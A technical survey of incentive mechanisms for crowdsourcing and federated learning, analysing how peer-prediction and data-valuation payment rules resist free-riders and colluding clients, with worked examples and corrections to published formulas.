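With many tasks, the organiser can apply the idea by choosing penalty tasks that have the same easy-to-compute signal as the bonus task. Suppose it knows that clients may be choosing labels by whether a photo's file-name hash is even or odd. If the bonus photo's hash is even, the organiser picks penalty photos whose hashes are also even. The colluders now agree on the penalty photos as well, so they earn 1 − 1 = 0, while honest clients still earn 0.18.

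The method also works against copying a known public model. If the organiser compares only photos to which the 70%-accurate model gives the same label, copiers earn nothing, even when their peers are honest. Honest clients earn 0.15 per photo, slightly less than before, because the model's label already reveals part of what they know. But a client with honest peers will now train at a cost of up to 0.15, compared with 0.06 before.

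The organiser cannot correct for a signal it does not know about. If a coalition adds a secret password to each file name before hashing it, only its members can calculate the resulting labels, and they earn 0.5 again.

### Crowd workers who submit a language model's answers

Crowd workers can now agree with little effort by submitting a language model's answers, which the organiser can at least imitate. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study in which as many as 40% of Mechanical Turk workers used language models to summarise texts. Software that detects machine-written prose is of little use when workers pick one answer from a list. In the paper's method, the organiser therefore puts the same questions to a language model and scores workers on the agreement that the model's answers do not explain.

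Their method is a version of CA. For each answer k that the organiser's model can give, they calculate a separate delta matrix,

Δₖ(a, b) = P(a, b | k) − P(a | k) · P(b | k),

where a and b are two workers' answers to the same question. The rest works as in CA, except that the bonus and penalty questions must both be ones to which the model answered k.

The method's guarantee depends on how workers cheat. Some workers answer some questions honestly and copy or guess the rest, which Zhang and colleagues call a naive strategy. The method works against them if two honest workers agree with each other more than a copier agrees with an honest worker or another copier, after accounting for the organiser's model answers. A more elaborate cheat combines their own judgement with the model's answer, for example by answering "no" only when both are "no". To rule out a gain from this, the organiser's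 answers must explain essentially all of the agreement among copiers, and between copiers and the truth.

Zhang and colleagues tested these conditions on two collections of human labels. In one, Mechanical Turk workers had marked 3,459 social-media comments as hateful, offensive or toxic, with five workers per comment. In the other, people had compared two language-model answers to each of 10,461 prompts. Five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, each answered every question three times, to simulate the answers of two cheating workers and the organiser.

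The stronger condition generally failed because two sets of answers from the same model remained related even after allowing for a third set from that model. This link was often stronger when the organiser used a different model from the cheats. The weaker condition generally held when the organiser and the cheats used the same model. On the prompt comparisons, GPT-4's labels at first had more in common with human labels than two experts' labels had with each other, but the order reversed once Zhang and colleagues took another set of GPT-4 answers into account.

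They then replaced some of the real workers with simulated cheats. Up to 20% of the workers copied GPT-4, up to 20% answered at random, and up to 20% gave the most common label on 90% of questions. For each score, the table gives the probability that a randomly chosen original worker scores higher than a randomly chosen cheat, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The tenth percentile across mixtures of cheats is in brackets. The third method, expectation-maximisation, estimates the true answers and each worker's error rates together.

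| Labels | Output agreement | CA | Expectation-maximisation | CA given the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.66 (0.45) | 0.84 (0.75) | 0.81 (0.70) | 0.85 (0.81) |
| Offensive | 0.80 (0.68) | 0.92 (0.88) | 0.89 (0.82) | 0.94 (0.91) |
| Toxic | 0.60 (0.40) | 0.89 (0.83) | 0.85 (0.79) | 0.91 (0.87) |
| Preferred answer | 0.65 (0.40) | 0.70 (0.43) | 0.68 (0.41) | 0.85 (0.77) |

The gain over ordinary CA is small for the three kinds of offensive comment and large for the prompt comparisons. Ordinary CA ranked cheats above real workers more often than not on the comparisons when the mixture of cheats was unfavourable. Having the model answer half the questions was usually enough to beat ordinary CA, and 20% was sometimes enough. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an organiser who does not know which model the cheats use should calculate the score for each likely model and take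 the lowest. The older methods did as well or better when there were few copiers or each copier used a different model.

These results concern detection, since the simulated cheats followed fixed strategies regardless of payment. Some of the original workers may also have been cheating, which would make every method look worse than it is. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and workers in 2026 can use far better ones. Zhang and colleagues warn that if models greatly surpass people at a task, the remaining agreement between human workers may no longer reflect the truth, and the method could reward shared mistakes.

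A federation differs from this setting because its honest clients also submit a model's answers. Many of them will have started from a public model and adjusted it with their private data, so their errors will resemble that model's. If the organiser corrects for agreement with the public model's labels, it pays clients only for agreeing on what their private data changed, which is close to what it wants to pay for. But a client whose careful training confirms most of the public model's labels will earn little more than one that copied them.

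## Peer prediction enters federated learning, 2020 to 2021

The crowdsourcing rules score labels, but a federated client can also submit the model that produces them. Two early designs used these models, and both kept a central server to calculate the scores. Liu and Wei (2020), in *Incentives for Federated Learning*, compared clients' models by the labels they gave to shared inputs. Lv and colleagues (2021) compared the models' parameters directly, which removed the need for shared inputs.

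### Scoring a classifier by its predictions

In Liu and Wei's design, which they call hypothesis elicitation, each client trains a classifier on its private data and sends it to the server. The server holds a public unlabelled set. For each photo x, it runs the client's classifier f and a peer's classifier g, draws two other photos, x′ and x″, at random, and pays the client

S(f(x), g(x)) − S(f(x′), g(x″)).

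This is Correlated Agreement (CA), so S depends only on the signs of the delta matrix.

With only two labels, the server may not need to estimate the delta matrix. A classifier has two error rates: the share of A photos that it labels B, and the share of B photos that it labels A. Liu and Wei proved that only matching labels have positive entries if these rates add up to less than 1 for both classifiers and the classifiers' errors are independent given the true label. The client's average payment per photo is then

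(1 − α − β) · V,

where α and β are the peer's error rates and V is what the client would earn if the server compared it with the true labels. When the labels are balanced, V is the client's accuracy minus 0.5. For two clients who are right 80% of the time, this gives 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, the same as in the running example.

More accurate classifiers therefore earn more, provided the labels are balanced. On the medical scans, a classifier that always answers "healthy" is right 90% of the time, more often than a trained client, but earns nothing.

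Since the server runs the classifiers itself, clients can no longer choose labels by file name. They can still produce matching labels with little effort by submitting the same untrained network, whose labels depend on the picture but are unrelated to the animal in it. If that network gives each label half the time, two clients who submit it earn as much as two who label by file name. Liu and Wei proved that honest reporting is an equilibrium, but their proof represents a dishonest classifier as the honest one with some labels changed at random, so it does not cover a client that submits a different network altogether.

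Liu and Wei also calculated how many hostile clients the rule can withstand. If a fraction γ of the clients are hostile, honesty remains the best choice for the others when

(1 − γ) / γ > (1 − α* − β*) / (1 − α − β).

Here α and β are the error rates of the honest clients' classifiers, and α* and β* are those of the best possible classifier. A hostile client does the most damage by submitting the best possible classifier with its labels reversed. If honest clients already match the best possible accuracy, the rule withstands any hostile share below half. If they are right 80% of the time and the best classifier is right 95% of the time, the limit is 40%. When this condition holds, an honest client loses by altering its own labels, but colluders can still earn more than honest clients. In the running example, they do so once they make up 26.5% of the federation.

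The experiments used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photos in ten classes. Liu and Wei trained a weaker and a stronger network on 25,000 images each. On 10,000 test images, the weaker network classified 99.37% of digits and 62.46% of photos correctly, and the stronger network 99.74% and 76.89%. In the tests without true labels, each network served as the other's peer. Liu and Wei then altered up to half of one network's labels, either replacing them with random other classes or swapping classes within five easily confused pairs.

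In most settings, the score fell as misreporting increased, as the formula predicts. With ten equally common classes, replacing half the labels with different ones at random should cut the average score for exact matches to 44% of its honest level. Swapping easily confused classes made the scores more erratic once it affected over 35% of the labels. A peer that confuses the same classes will sometimes match a swapped label.

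Liu and Wei also simulated a population in which 30% of the clients were hostile. They made small changes to each image, designed to fool the peer's network, and gave the resulting prediction a weight of 0.3 in the peer's answer. Misreporting still lowered the score steadily on the digits, but the decline was less regular on the photos. The experiment tests how well the score tolerates a corrupted peer, but it provides little evidence about collusion for pay because the simulated attackers did not try to earn anything.

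Liu and Wei also considered a market in which clients submit classifiers one after another, and each earns the improvement in score over the previous one. If the server has true labels, the total payment depends only on the first and last classifiers, because the intermediate scores cancel out. Without true labels, the server needs an independent classifier for comparison, and a client could enter the market and supply that classifier too. Liu and Wei's remedy is to collect C independent classifiers in a separate survey, pay for them by CA, and draw one at random to settle the market. With balanced labels, a client then has no reason to submit a classifier whose accuracy is lower than its honest one's by more than

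λ / ((1 − α − β) · (C + λ(C − 1))),

where λ scales the market payments, and α and β are the error rates of the survey classifiers. With λ = 1 and survey classifiers that are right 80% of the time, the limit is about 9 percentage points for ten classifiers and under 1 point for a hundred. A small federation could not easily find a hundred independent classifiers.

### Parameters as tasks

Lv and colleagues treated each model parameter as a task, so they needed no public photos. Training changes each parameter from its value in the last global model. The server sorts these changes into h levels, and the level of a client's change is its signal for that task. All clients train the same network, so they share all the tasks. Even a small network provides many tasks. The one Lv and colleagues used for handwritten digits had 159,010 parameters.

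Their rule, Pairwise Correlated Agreement, calculates a separate delta matrix for each pair of clients. With non-IID data, two clients with similar photos will move their parameters in similar ways, while two with different photos may not, so a single matrix would misjudge many pairs. The server proceeds as follows:

1. It divides the parameters at random into bonus parameters and penalty parameters.
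2. It picks several random peers for each client (five in the experiments).
3. For each client and peer, it divides all the parameters at random into two equal halves.
4. It estimates a delta matrix from the reports in each half, which gives Δ₁ and Δ₂.
5. For each bonus parameter in the first half, it looks up the two clients' levels in Δ₂ and gives 1 if the entry is positive and 0 otherwise. From this it subtracts the score for two different penalty parameters in the first half, one from the client and one from the peer.
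6. It scores the second half in the same way using Δ₁, and averages over all bonus parameters and peers. The result, Q, lies between −1 and 1.

As in the version of CA with estimated signs, scoring each half with the other half's matrix prevents a report from influencing its own score. Suppose a client reports the highest level for only one parameter. In the half containing that parameter, the highest level and the peer's level occur together once, which is more than chance would predict. That half's matrix therefore has a positive entry for the pair, and scoring the report with it would give the client the bonus whatever the peer had reported. The other half's matrix avoids this because the client never reports the highest level there.

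Lv and colleagues stated that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no strategy can gain more than ε over honest reporting if the number of samples is on the order of 9h² · log(1/δ) / ε². They omitted the proof for lack of space. With eight levels, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the expression comes to about 173,000, slightly more than the number of parameters in their digit network. With 256 levels, which they used in a second experiment, it is 1,024 times as large. These figures are only a rough guide because the expression leaves out a constant factor, but they suggest that finer levels require many more samples.

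The scores can determine payments, and they can also replace the data sizes that clients report about themselves in federated averaging. In this version, called Fed-PCA, client i's weight in the new global model is

exp(aQᵢ) / Σ exp(aQⱼ),

where a controls how strongly the scores matter. With a = 10, a client that scores 0.3 receives about 20 times the weight of one that scores 0. A client can no longer increase its influence by claiming to have more data.

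### Results on MNIST and Taobao

For the digit experiment, Lv and colleagues sorted the MNIST images by digit, cut them into blocks of 300 and gave each of 100 clients two random blocks, so most clients saw only a few digits. Twenty clients took part in each round. Free-riders sent random noise as their changes instead of training. When they made up at most 20% of the clients, Fed-PCA gave them almost no weight, while federated averaging gave each the usual 5%. When they made up 50%, their weight under Fed-PCA rose but stayed below 5%. When all clients were honest, Fed-PCA reached 94.21% accuracy after 100 rounds, and federated averaging reached 94.58%.

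In the other experiment, a model predicted which products users would click on, using 30 days of records from the Chinese shopping platform Taobao. Lv and colleagues measured how often the model ranked a product the user had clicked higher than one the user had not, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Under ordinary averaging, the score fell substantially with free-riders as just 25% of clients. Fed-PCA gave free-riders no weight when they made up at most 30% of clients, and about half the weight of honest clients when they made up 50%.

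Fed-PCA also outperformed federated averaging on the Taobao data when all clients were honest. Lv and colleagues suggest that real users' records contain many useless items, such as accidental clicks, which makes the amount of data a poor guide to its value.

They also tested clients that trained properly and then added noise for privacy. On MNIST, the rule gave these clients almost no weight once the noise scale reached 0.05, but smaller, harmless amounts of noise had little effect on their weight. This tolerance is useful in a payment rule because it leaves clients some room to protect their data. However, none of the free-riders or noisy clients in these experiments coordinated their changes.

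The idea of treating parameters as tasks outlasted this design. Witt and colleagues still described training a parameter as a task in 2026. In another paper that year, Witt and colleagues applied a related rule to adapters, which are small trainable additions to language models.

### Are parameters independent?

Lv and colleagues assumed that the signals for different parameters are independent and come from the same distribution. To check this, they compared two randomly chosen parameters of the Taobao model. Spearman's test for correlation gave a p-value of 0.185, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for a difference between distributions gave 0.343. Both values exceed the usual threshold of 0.05, and Lv and colleagues concluded that the tests adequately supported the assumption.

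This conclusion doesn't follow. A p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the hypothesis is true. A high value means the test did not detect a departure from independence, and a test with few observations often misses a real one. For example, if two parameters had a true correlation of 0.2 and the test used 50 observations, the p-value would exceed 0.05 about 70% of the time. Spearman's test also detects only relationships that mostly rise or mostly fall. Two parameters are also a tiny sample, since even the digit network contains over 12 billion pairs.

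The changes to different weights are also likely to be dependent on each other. In an ordinary neural network, the training steps for all the weights leading into a given unit share a factor, the error at that unit. Some weights also change much less than others. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, the weights attached to pixels at the edge of the image hardly move, because those pixels are nearly always blank. A free-rider could skip training, report small changes for those weights and larger ones elsewhere, and still agree with honest peers more often than chance.

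Lv and colleagues argue that neural networks are too complex for a client to work out how a particular parameter relates to its own interests. But a free-rider only needs to predict roughly how far the parameter will move, and the global models from earlier rounds can help with that.

### Free-riders who return the last model

Lin, Du and Liu (2019), in *Free-riders in Federated Learning*, introduced the idea of a client that fabricates its updates to collect rewards or gain access to the model. Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi (2020), in *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning*, then studied free-riders who want the finished model and therefore take care not to damage it. The simplest sends back the global model exactly as it received it. If free-riders claim a share s of all the training data, the server calculates

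new w = (1 − s) · (average of the honest clients' models) + s · w.

Each round moves the global model in the same direction as before, but only 1 − s times as far. Fraboni and colleagues proved that, on average, it still converges to the model the honest clients would have produced alone.

The server can easily catch this free-rider because its parameters never change. A disguised free-rider therefore adds a little random noise to the model it returns. In the experiments, it did this without any data. It set the initial amount of noise based on how far the global model had moved between the first two rounds, then reduced the noise each round because the changes from honest training also tend to shrink.

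Fraboni and colleagues tested one, five and 45 free-riders alongside five honest clients, on tasks that included predicting the next character in Shakespeare's works. Final accuracy stayed within the ordinary variation between honest runs. Training slowed only slightly when free-riders claimed half the data. When they claimed 90%, training became too slow to finish in a reasonable number of rounds, although accuracy had already reached its usual level.

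These free-riders did little harm, whereas a 25% share of free-riders did substantial damage in Lv and colleagues' Taobao experiment. Both groups in effect returned the last global model plus noise, since Lv and colleagues' clients reported changes from that model. But Lv and colleagues' free-riders used the same amount of noise in every round, even when honest clients' models were barely changing. Substantial damage is therefore a sign of careless free-riding, and a server that monitors only the model's accuracy will miss careful free-riders.

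Many defences look for outliers, and Fraboni and colleagues point out that disguised updates are designed not to stand out. Pairwise Correlated Agreement should do better because it checks whether a client's changes are related to its peers' changes. Fresh random noise is unrelated to those changes, even when its size is realistic, so it should earn nothing on average. Lv and colleagues did not test noise that shrinks over time, but the theory of Correlated Agreement covers it as long as the tasks are interchangeable.

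Free-riders can disguise themselves better by starting from the last change in the global model. *FRIDA* (2024), which uses privacy attacks to detect free-riders, describes free-riders who add noise to the previous round's global gradient (the combined direction in which clients moved the model). Every client can easily calculate this direction from two successive global models, and it contains real information from earlier training. Copying it therefore earns rewards in the same way as copying a public model's labels. A copier earns something when scored against honest peers, and two copiers who leave out the noise can each earn more than honest clients do.

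### Paying for data by pointwise mutual information

Comparing labels or parameters one at a time requires many similar tasks. Chen, Shen and Zheng (2020), in *Truthful Data Acquisition via Peer Prediction*, avoided this by comparing whole datasets according to what they imply about a model. They had in mind a buyer with a fixed budget and no test data. The buyer starts with a prior p(θ), the probability of each possible setting θ of the model's parameters. A client's dataset Dᵢ changes these probabilities to p(θ | Dᵢ), and the other clients' combined data D₋ᵢ changes them to p(θ | D₋ᵢ). The client's score is

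ln Σ over θ [p(θ | Dᵢ) · p(θ | D₋ᵢ) / p(θ)].

If the datasets are independent given θ, this score is the pointwise mutual information between them, which measures how much more likely the others' data become once the buyer has seen the client's. Qiu and colleagues later used the same kind of logarithmic score for language models.

Suppose θ has two equally likely values, and each of two hospitals has data that make one of them 80% probable. If both datasets favour the same value, each hospital scores ln 1.36 ≈ 0.31. If they favour different values, each scores ln 0.64 ≈ −0.45. Honest hospitals agree 68% of the time, so their average score is 0.066. A hospital that submits its records twice, as though they were independent, makes its favoured value appear 94% probable. It then gains more when the hospitals agree but loses more when they disagree, and its average score falls to 0.048. By contrast,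 duplication increased a client's reward under the 2020 measure of Sim and colleagues.

Honest submission is always an equilibrium, though not always a strict one. Chen and colleagues call a payment sensitive if a client expects to be paid less for submitting any dataset that leads to different conclusions about θ than its real data would. If θ has k possible values and each produces a different distribution of data, the payment is sensitive when the other clients together have at least k − 1 data points. Sensitivity is harder to guarantee when θ is continuous. For example, when the aim is to estimate the mean of a normal distribution with known variance, the payment penalises duplicating or withholding data but not necessarily other changes.

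The method needs a prior and a model that everyone accepts, datasets that are related only through θ, and verified identities so that nobody can submit twice. The buyer also has to avoid negative payments and stay within its budget B. Chen and colleagues therefore rescale each score s to

(B / n) · (s − L) / (R − L),

where n is the number of clients, and L and R are the lowest and highest possible scores. They warned that someone without any data could then submit a fabricated dataset and expect a positive payment, and could multiply the gain with fake accounts.

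This problem can be large, as in the hospital example. If its two datasets are the only possible ones, the rescaled rule pays a full share for agreement and nothing for disagreement. This is output agreement, so two hospitals that always submit the same invented dataset receive full shares.

A second version, for data collected every day, compares a client's data with the others' data from the same day and from the next day, much as CA compares bonus and penalty tasks. Clients who submit the same invented dataset every day now earn no more than they would with unrelated data. But a group that chooses between two invented datasets according to the date still earns more than honest clients, just as clients who label by file name do under CA.

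Calculating the score is also difficult for large models, because the formula adds up over every possible θ. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Proper Dataset Valuation by Pointwise Mutual Information*, found a shortcut. For a client's data D and test data T, the score equals

ln [p(θ | D) · p(θ | T) / (p(θ) · p(θ | D, T))]

at any single value of θ. In the hospital example, with the second hospital's data as T, the value that both favour gives 0.8 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.941) = 1.36, as before. In tests on image datasets with known mutual information, the estimates' rank correlation with the true values was about 0.97, compared with 0.63 to 0.77 for the best alternative. The paper uses the score to judge ways of selecting training data and relies on a test set, but the formula works equally well with another client's data in its place.

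*A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (2025) includes a mechanism for federated learning that rewards clients with data. It measures how poorly a client's submission fits the other clients' data, then gives the client a random subset of that data, which is smaller when the fit is worse. An honest client receives, on average, data worth the midpoint between the value of its own dataset and the value of everyone else's. The organiser doesn't need money for rewards, but clients must let others use their records.

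### Adding fair shares

The logarithmic score gives two clients the same reward. The 2026 mechanism of Sim and colleagues avoids this by calculating Shapley values on a hidden validation set. It gave 0.098 to a client with 400 data points and 0.066 to one with 300. In another example, one client's 250 points repeated part of a larger client's data, while another client had 300 points of its own. When the two were scored separately, the client with repeated data scored slightly higher, 0.135 to 0.131, but its Shapley value was lower, 0.042 to 0.049.

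Sim and colleagues also described a version that needs no validation set from outside:

1. The mediator splits each client's data at random into a training part and a validation part.
2. It uses each validation part in turn to score every group of clients by how much the group's training data improve the prediction of that part.
3. It calculates every client's Shapley value for each validation part.
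4. It pays each client the sum of its Shapley values, leaving out the one based on the client's own validation part.

Without the last step, a client could submit data designed to predict itself well. However, the step allows only a weaker form of fairness. Two clients who contribute equally may receive different amounts because the mediator scores them on slightly different validation data.

Sim and colleagues tested this version with three clients on synthetic data, heart-disease records and power-plant measurements. One client tried five manipulations: withholding half its data, submitting three copies, corrupting its labels, corrupting its inputs, and adding invented examples with wrong labels. On all three datasets, the client earned its highest average reward when it was honest. Its invented examples also reduced the honest clients' rewards, because the mediator scored those clients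 partly on false data.

This test had only one dishonest client at a time, and the proofs also assume that the other clients are honest. Clients who all submitted similar invented data could predict one another's validation parts very well, and the mediator would have no outside data to expose them. The mechanism also relies on a trusted mediator to evaluate every client's dataset. Sim and colleagues left to future work the problem of truthfulness in federated learning, where clients share only updates over many rounds.

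## The peer truth serum on a blockchain, 2021 to 2026

Liu and Wei, Lv and colleagues, and Sim and colleagues all relied on a central party to calculate the scores. In 2021, Witt and colleagues used a smart contract instead. Their rule, the Peer Truth Serum for Federated Distillation, adapts Radanovic and colleagues' peer truth serum for crowdsourcing. In 2023, Witt, Zafar and colleagues presented the system in a journal article, *Decentralized and Incentivized Federated Learning*, and again described the system as incentive-compatible.

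In *Infochain*, Goel, van Schreven and colleagues (2019) had already programmed output agreement, Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule and the crowdsourcing serum as smart contracts on Ethereum, a public blockchain. Their system paid people to answer questions such as whether a web service had responded within one second. In the federated version, clients must train a model before they can answer, and they then learn from the combined answers.

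### One round of the protocol

The clients first agree on the task, the public unlabelled set, the possible labels, the size of the deposit, and two payment settings, λ and β. One of them, or an outsider, puts a contract with these terms on the blockchain. A round then has eight steps:

1. Each client registers its blockchain address and pays the deposit into the contract.
2. It trains a model on its private data.
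3. It runs the model on the public photos and keeps only the most likely label for each.
4. It counts how often it used each label, then sends the contract a hash of its labels, the counts and a random number called a salt.
5. Once enough clients have committed, or time runs out, each client reveals its labels, counts and salt. The contract hashes them again and accepts them only if the result matches the earlier hash.
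6. The contract takes a majority vote on each photo.
7. It scores each client against the others who labelled the same photos, and pays out.
8. The clients download the winning labels and train on the public photos with them.

Steps 4 and 5 are the commit-and-reveal scheme that keeps clients from copying one another. The salt prevents them from testing guesses about a peer's labels. Without it, a client could hash the labels of a well-known public model and check whether the result matched a peer's hash.

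A client forfeits its deposit, a penalty known as slashing, if it commits but never reveals or if it submits false counts. The contract cannot slash a client for wrong labels because it has no correct labels to compare them with.

The protocol as printed lets a free-rider copy another client's labels. The hash does not include the client's address, so a free-rider can submit a duplicate of another client's hash, wait for that client to reveal its labels and salt, and then reveal the same ones. Adding the address to the hashed data would prevent this.

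Clients count their own labels to reduce the contract's work, and Witt and colleagues leave open how to check the counts. But the contract already has to read every label to hold the vote, so it could count them itself with little extra work.

### The frequency term and the penalty

For each photo to which client i gives the label x, it earns

λ · (average over peers of [1/Rᵢ(x) if the peer also gave x, and 0 otherwise] − β).

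Here Rᵢ(x) is the share of x among the labels that the other clients submitted for the whole public set. With β = 1, the expected payment is the same as under the crowdsourcing serum. The examples below set λ to 1.

As under the crowdsourcing serum, a client that skips training and guesses x matches a peer with probability Rᵢ(x). It therefore expects

Rᵢ(x) · 1/Rᵢ(x) − β = 1 − β.

This is the same for every label. In the running example, with balanced labels and 80% accuracy, honest clients match with probability 0.68 and each match pays 2, so they earn 1.36 − β. Training therefore adds 0.36 per photo, whatever β is.

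Since β lowers the pay for every label equally, it cannot affect which label a client prefers to submit. It matters because clients may skip photos, and a skipped photo earns nothing. With β above 1, a client that can only guess does better to stay silent. If c is the cost of effort per photo, a trained client should submit x only if its chance of a match is at least

Rᵢ(x) · (c/λ + β).

With ten equally common labels and no cost, this threshold is 10% when β is 1 and 50% when β is 5. The federation can raise β to keep out doubtful labels.

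Witt and colleagues have each client estimate its chance of matching a peer by multiplying its model's accuracy by the probability the model gives to the chosen label. If the model is 90% accurate and gives the label a probability of 80%, the estimate is 72%. But this estimates the chance that the label is correct, which can differ from the chance of a match because the peer may be wrong. It also assumes that the client's private data are representative of everyone's, which isn't true of non-IID data.

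A high β can also discourage clients from submitting labels when one label is much more common than the other. In the medical-scan example, where 90% of scans are healthy (type A), a client that sees A expects a reward of 1.06 − β and one that sees B expects 1.48 − β. If β is 1.2, clients do better to skip every scan that looks healthy. But if they all do this, every submitted label is B, the frequency term rises to 1, and a match earns 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so clients do better to submit nothing.

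The printed formulas for Rᵢ contain an error that favours guessing. They divide the other clients' label counts by a number that includes client i. With ten clients, the shares therefore add up to 0.9 instead of 1, and a guess earns 1.11 − β. The error grows when clients skip photos, because the pseudocode also uses the number of photos that client i labelled instead of the number its peers labelled. If nine peers each label half the photos and an idle client labels all of them, the shares add up to 0.45 and guessing earns 2.22 − β. Dividing by the number of labels the peers submitted corrects both faults.

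### Merging two labels

Suppose all clients agree to report x whenever their model returns x or y. They match more often, but x becomes more common, so each match pays less. Witt and colleagues write that the two effects exactly offset each other. If this were so, clients would be indifferent between merging and honest reporting. In fact they lose by merging. Let P(x, x) be the probability that two honest clients both see x, and so on. Merging then changes the combined contribution of the two labels from

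P(x, x)/R(x) + P(y, y)/R(y) to [P(x, x) + 2P(x, y) + P(y, y)] / [R(x) + R(y)].

The difference is

[P(x, x) · R(y)/R(x) + P(y, y) · R(x)/R(y) − 2P(x, y)] / [R(x) + R(y)].

Under the self-predicting condition, each of the first two terms in the numerator is larger than P(x, y), so the difference is positive. But it can be small, as with the difference of 0.04 per photo between honest clients and those who merged dogs and wolves.

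When clients make no mistakes, each label in use contributes R(x) · 1/R(x) = 1, so the payment is the number of labels in use minus β. These clients earn 10 − β if they use ten labels, 2 − β if they merge the ten into two, and 1 − β if they always give the same label.

### Uncommon labels

One aim of the frequency term is to pay more to clients who can recognise rare classes. Witt and colleagues acknowledge that it can also reward a client for reporting a label it believes to be wrong. In their example, a client thinks that a photo has an 80% chance of being a and a 20% chance of being b, while 90% of all reports are a and 10% are b. If peers report in line with the client's beliefs, it expects

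- 0.8/0.9 − β ≈ 0.89 − β from reporting a
- 0.2/0.1 − β = 2 − β from reporting b.

With β = 1, the client loses 0.11 by giving the label it believes and gains 1 by giving the other.

The photo has doubled the chance of b from 10% to 20%, and the serum rewards this increase. The problem did not arise in the scan example because the client there received only a label. Real models return probabilities, and signals more detailed than the reports cause problems here, as Frongillo and colleagues found for output agreement.

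With two labels, reporting b pays more than reporting a whenever the client thinks a peer is more likely than usual to report b. If b is the right label for 10% of the photos and peers' reports are informative, this holds for every photo the client considers more than 10% likely to be b. The majority vote could therefore label many photos b even though every client believes they are probably a, and the clients would then train on those labels.

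Witt and colleagues point out that the condition always holds when the labels are equally common. Choosing a balanced public set would therefore avoid the problem, but a federation without correct labels can only estimate whether its set is balanced.

The frequency term also lets two clients profit at the others' expense. Suppose the allowed labels are "cat", "dog" and "fox", but the public set of 10,000 photos contains no foxes. Two of ten clients agree to label the same 100 photos "fox" and label the rest honestly. For each of the two, "fox" makes up only 1 in 900 of the other clients' labels, so a match pays 900. Averaged over nine peers, each client earns 100 for each of those photos, or 10,000 in total. With β = 1, this raises the pair's average pay over the whole set from 0.36 to about 1.35 per photo. The trick works only with labels that honest clients rarely or never use.

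### The assumption of honest peers

Witt and colleagues define an incentive-compatible rule as one under which honest work is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the others do. But their argument assumes that the other clients are honest, so it establishes at most an equilibrium. *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) states the same condition for an earlier version of the rule, which works "provided that other agents are honest". Honesty is not dominant, because if every peer swaps the two labels in the running example, an honest client matches only 32% of the time and earns 0.64 − β, less than the 1 − β it would get by guessing.

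If all clients always answer A, the frequency term is 1 and each client earns 1 − β. This is less than the 1.36 − β each would earn in an honest group, unless training costs more than 0.36. Always answering A is still an equilibrium among clients that submit labels, because a client that is the only one to train never finds a match when it answers B.

But two of the ten clients can break this equilibrium by working honestly. B is then so rare that their few matches on it pay very well, and each of the two earns 1.19 − β. Training is worthwhile for them if it costs less than 0.19. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, two honest clients among eight idle ones would gain only 0.02 each.

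Goel and colleagues considered participants who profit from a false answer, such as customers who report bad service to receive a refund that grows with the number of complaints. They proved that a large enough reward makes honesty a strict equilibrium for these participants. For a service that is good 95% of the time, with ten customers per question, they put the cost at about 1.2% of the maximum refund per customer. A federated client that wants to spoil a rival's model has a similar reason to lie, and a larger λ could outweigh that incentive.

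Everyone complaining is also still an equilibrium in this example. Goel and colleagues suggest threatening to run a trusted check whenever complaints exceed a threshold, and to penalise false complaints. A federation would need a trusted labeller to make the threat credible.

### Rewards from the clients' own deposits

In *Infochain*, the person asking the questions pays the rewards, and participants' deposits cover possible losses. In the 2021 federated design, the rewards come from the deposits, so clients that contribute more than average gain money from those that contribute less.

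Witt and colleagues do not specify how the contract converts scores into shares of this pool. If it pays out exactly what the clients put in and gives equal scores equal shares, clients who all score the same recover their deposits. This happens both when equally accurate clients all work honestly and when they all answer A, but answering A also saves them the cost of training. The uninformed equilibrium therefore leaves them with more money, and multiplying the scores by a larger λ cannot change this.

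Each client still has a reason to train. Suppose the contract returns the deposit plus the client's score minus the average score. In the running example with ten clients, one that guesses while the others work honestly scores 0.29 per photo below the average, so it gains by training if training costs less than that per photo. Each client therefore trains to avoid losing money to the others, although the group as a whole earns nothing.

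The group does gain a better model. Witt and colleagues assume that clients mainly want this and treat payment as secondary. In their formal analysis, however, they assume that the value of the better model equals the fixed cost of taking part, so the two cancel out. A pool of deposits suits hospitals that all need the same classifier, but a client with no use for the model would on average lose what it spent on training. To attract such clients, a sponsor would have to add outside money. The 0.36 per photo would then be a real gain over always giving the same answer.

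### Experiments with ten clients

Witt and colleagues tested the system with ten clients, each training LeNet, a small image-recognition network, on handwritten digits from EMNIST. The public set consisted of MNIST digits. The split of private data between clients ranged from almost even to very uneven, where some clients had few or no examples of certain digits.

One round of distillation made every client's model much more accurate, and the amount of private data mattered more than the number of public photos. Clients earned more if they had trained to a higher accuracy or held more data. When the private data were very uneven and clients could skip photos, the results suggested that a suitable β could keep poor labels out of the vote. This would help with a problem Kovalchuk and colleagues identified, where clients with no examples of a class count as much as clients that have them.

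Two further tests varied the share of dishonest clients. In one, some clients skipped training and gave random labels. In the other, which used 40,000 public photos, colluders trained properly but reported every digit from 0 to 4 as 0 and every digit from 5 to 9 as 9. Honest clients earned more than dishonest ones in both tests, even when a large share of the clients were dishonest.

The payment formula predicts these results. Assume that trained models make no mistakes and that the ten digits are equally common, and let q be the share of a client's peers who are dishonest. Against random reporters, an honest client earns 10 − 9q − β and a random one earns 1 − β. Against colluders, an honest client with at least one honest peer earns

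8 + 2/(1 + 4q) − β.

The eight digits that colluders never report become rarer as q rises, so matches on them pay more, which offsets the smaller number of honest peers. Colluders earn 2 − β whatever their share. An honest client therefore earns more than a colluder even if eight of its nine peers collude. If all nine collude, it earns only 0.4 − β and would earn more by colluding too.

Witt and colleagues state that, under their theory, colluders earn 1 − β, the same as random reporters. The correct figure is 2 − β. The difference matters when choosing the penalty, because any β between 1 and 2 makes random reporting unprofitable but still gives these colluders a positive reward before costs.

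This form of collusion was also an easy test, because the colluders trained fully and then discarded most of what they had learned. A group that wanted to avoid that work could choose labels by file name and earn up to 10 − β.

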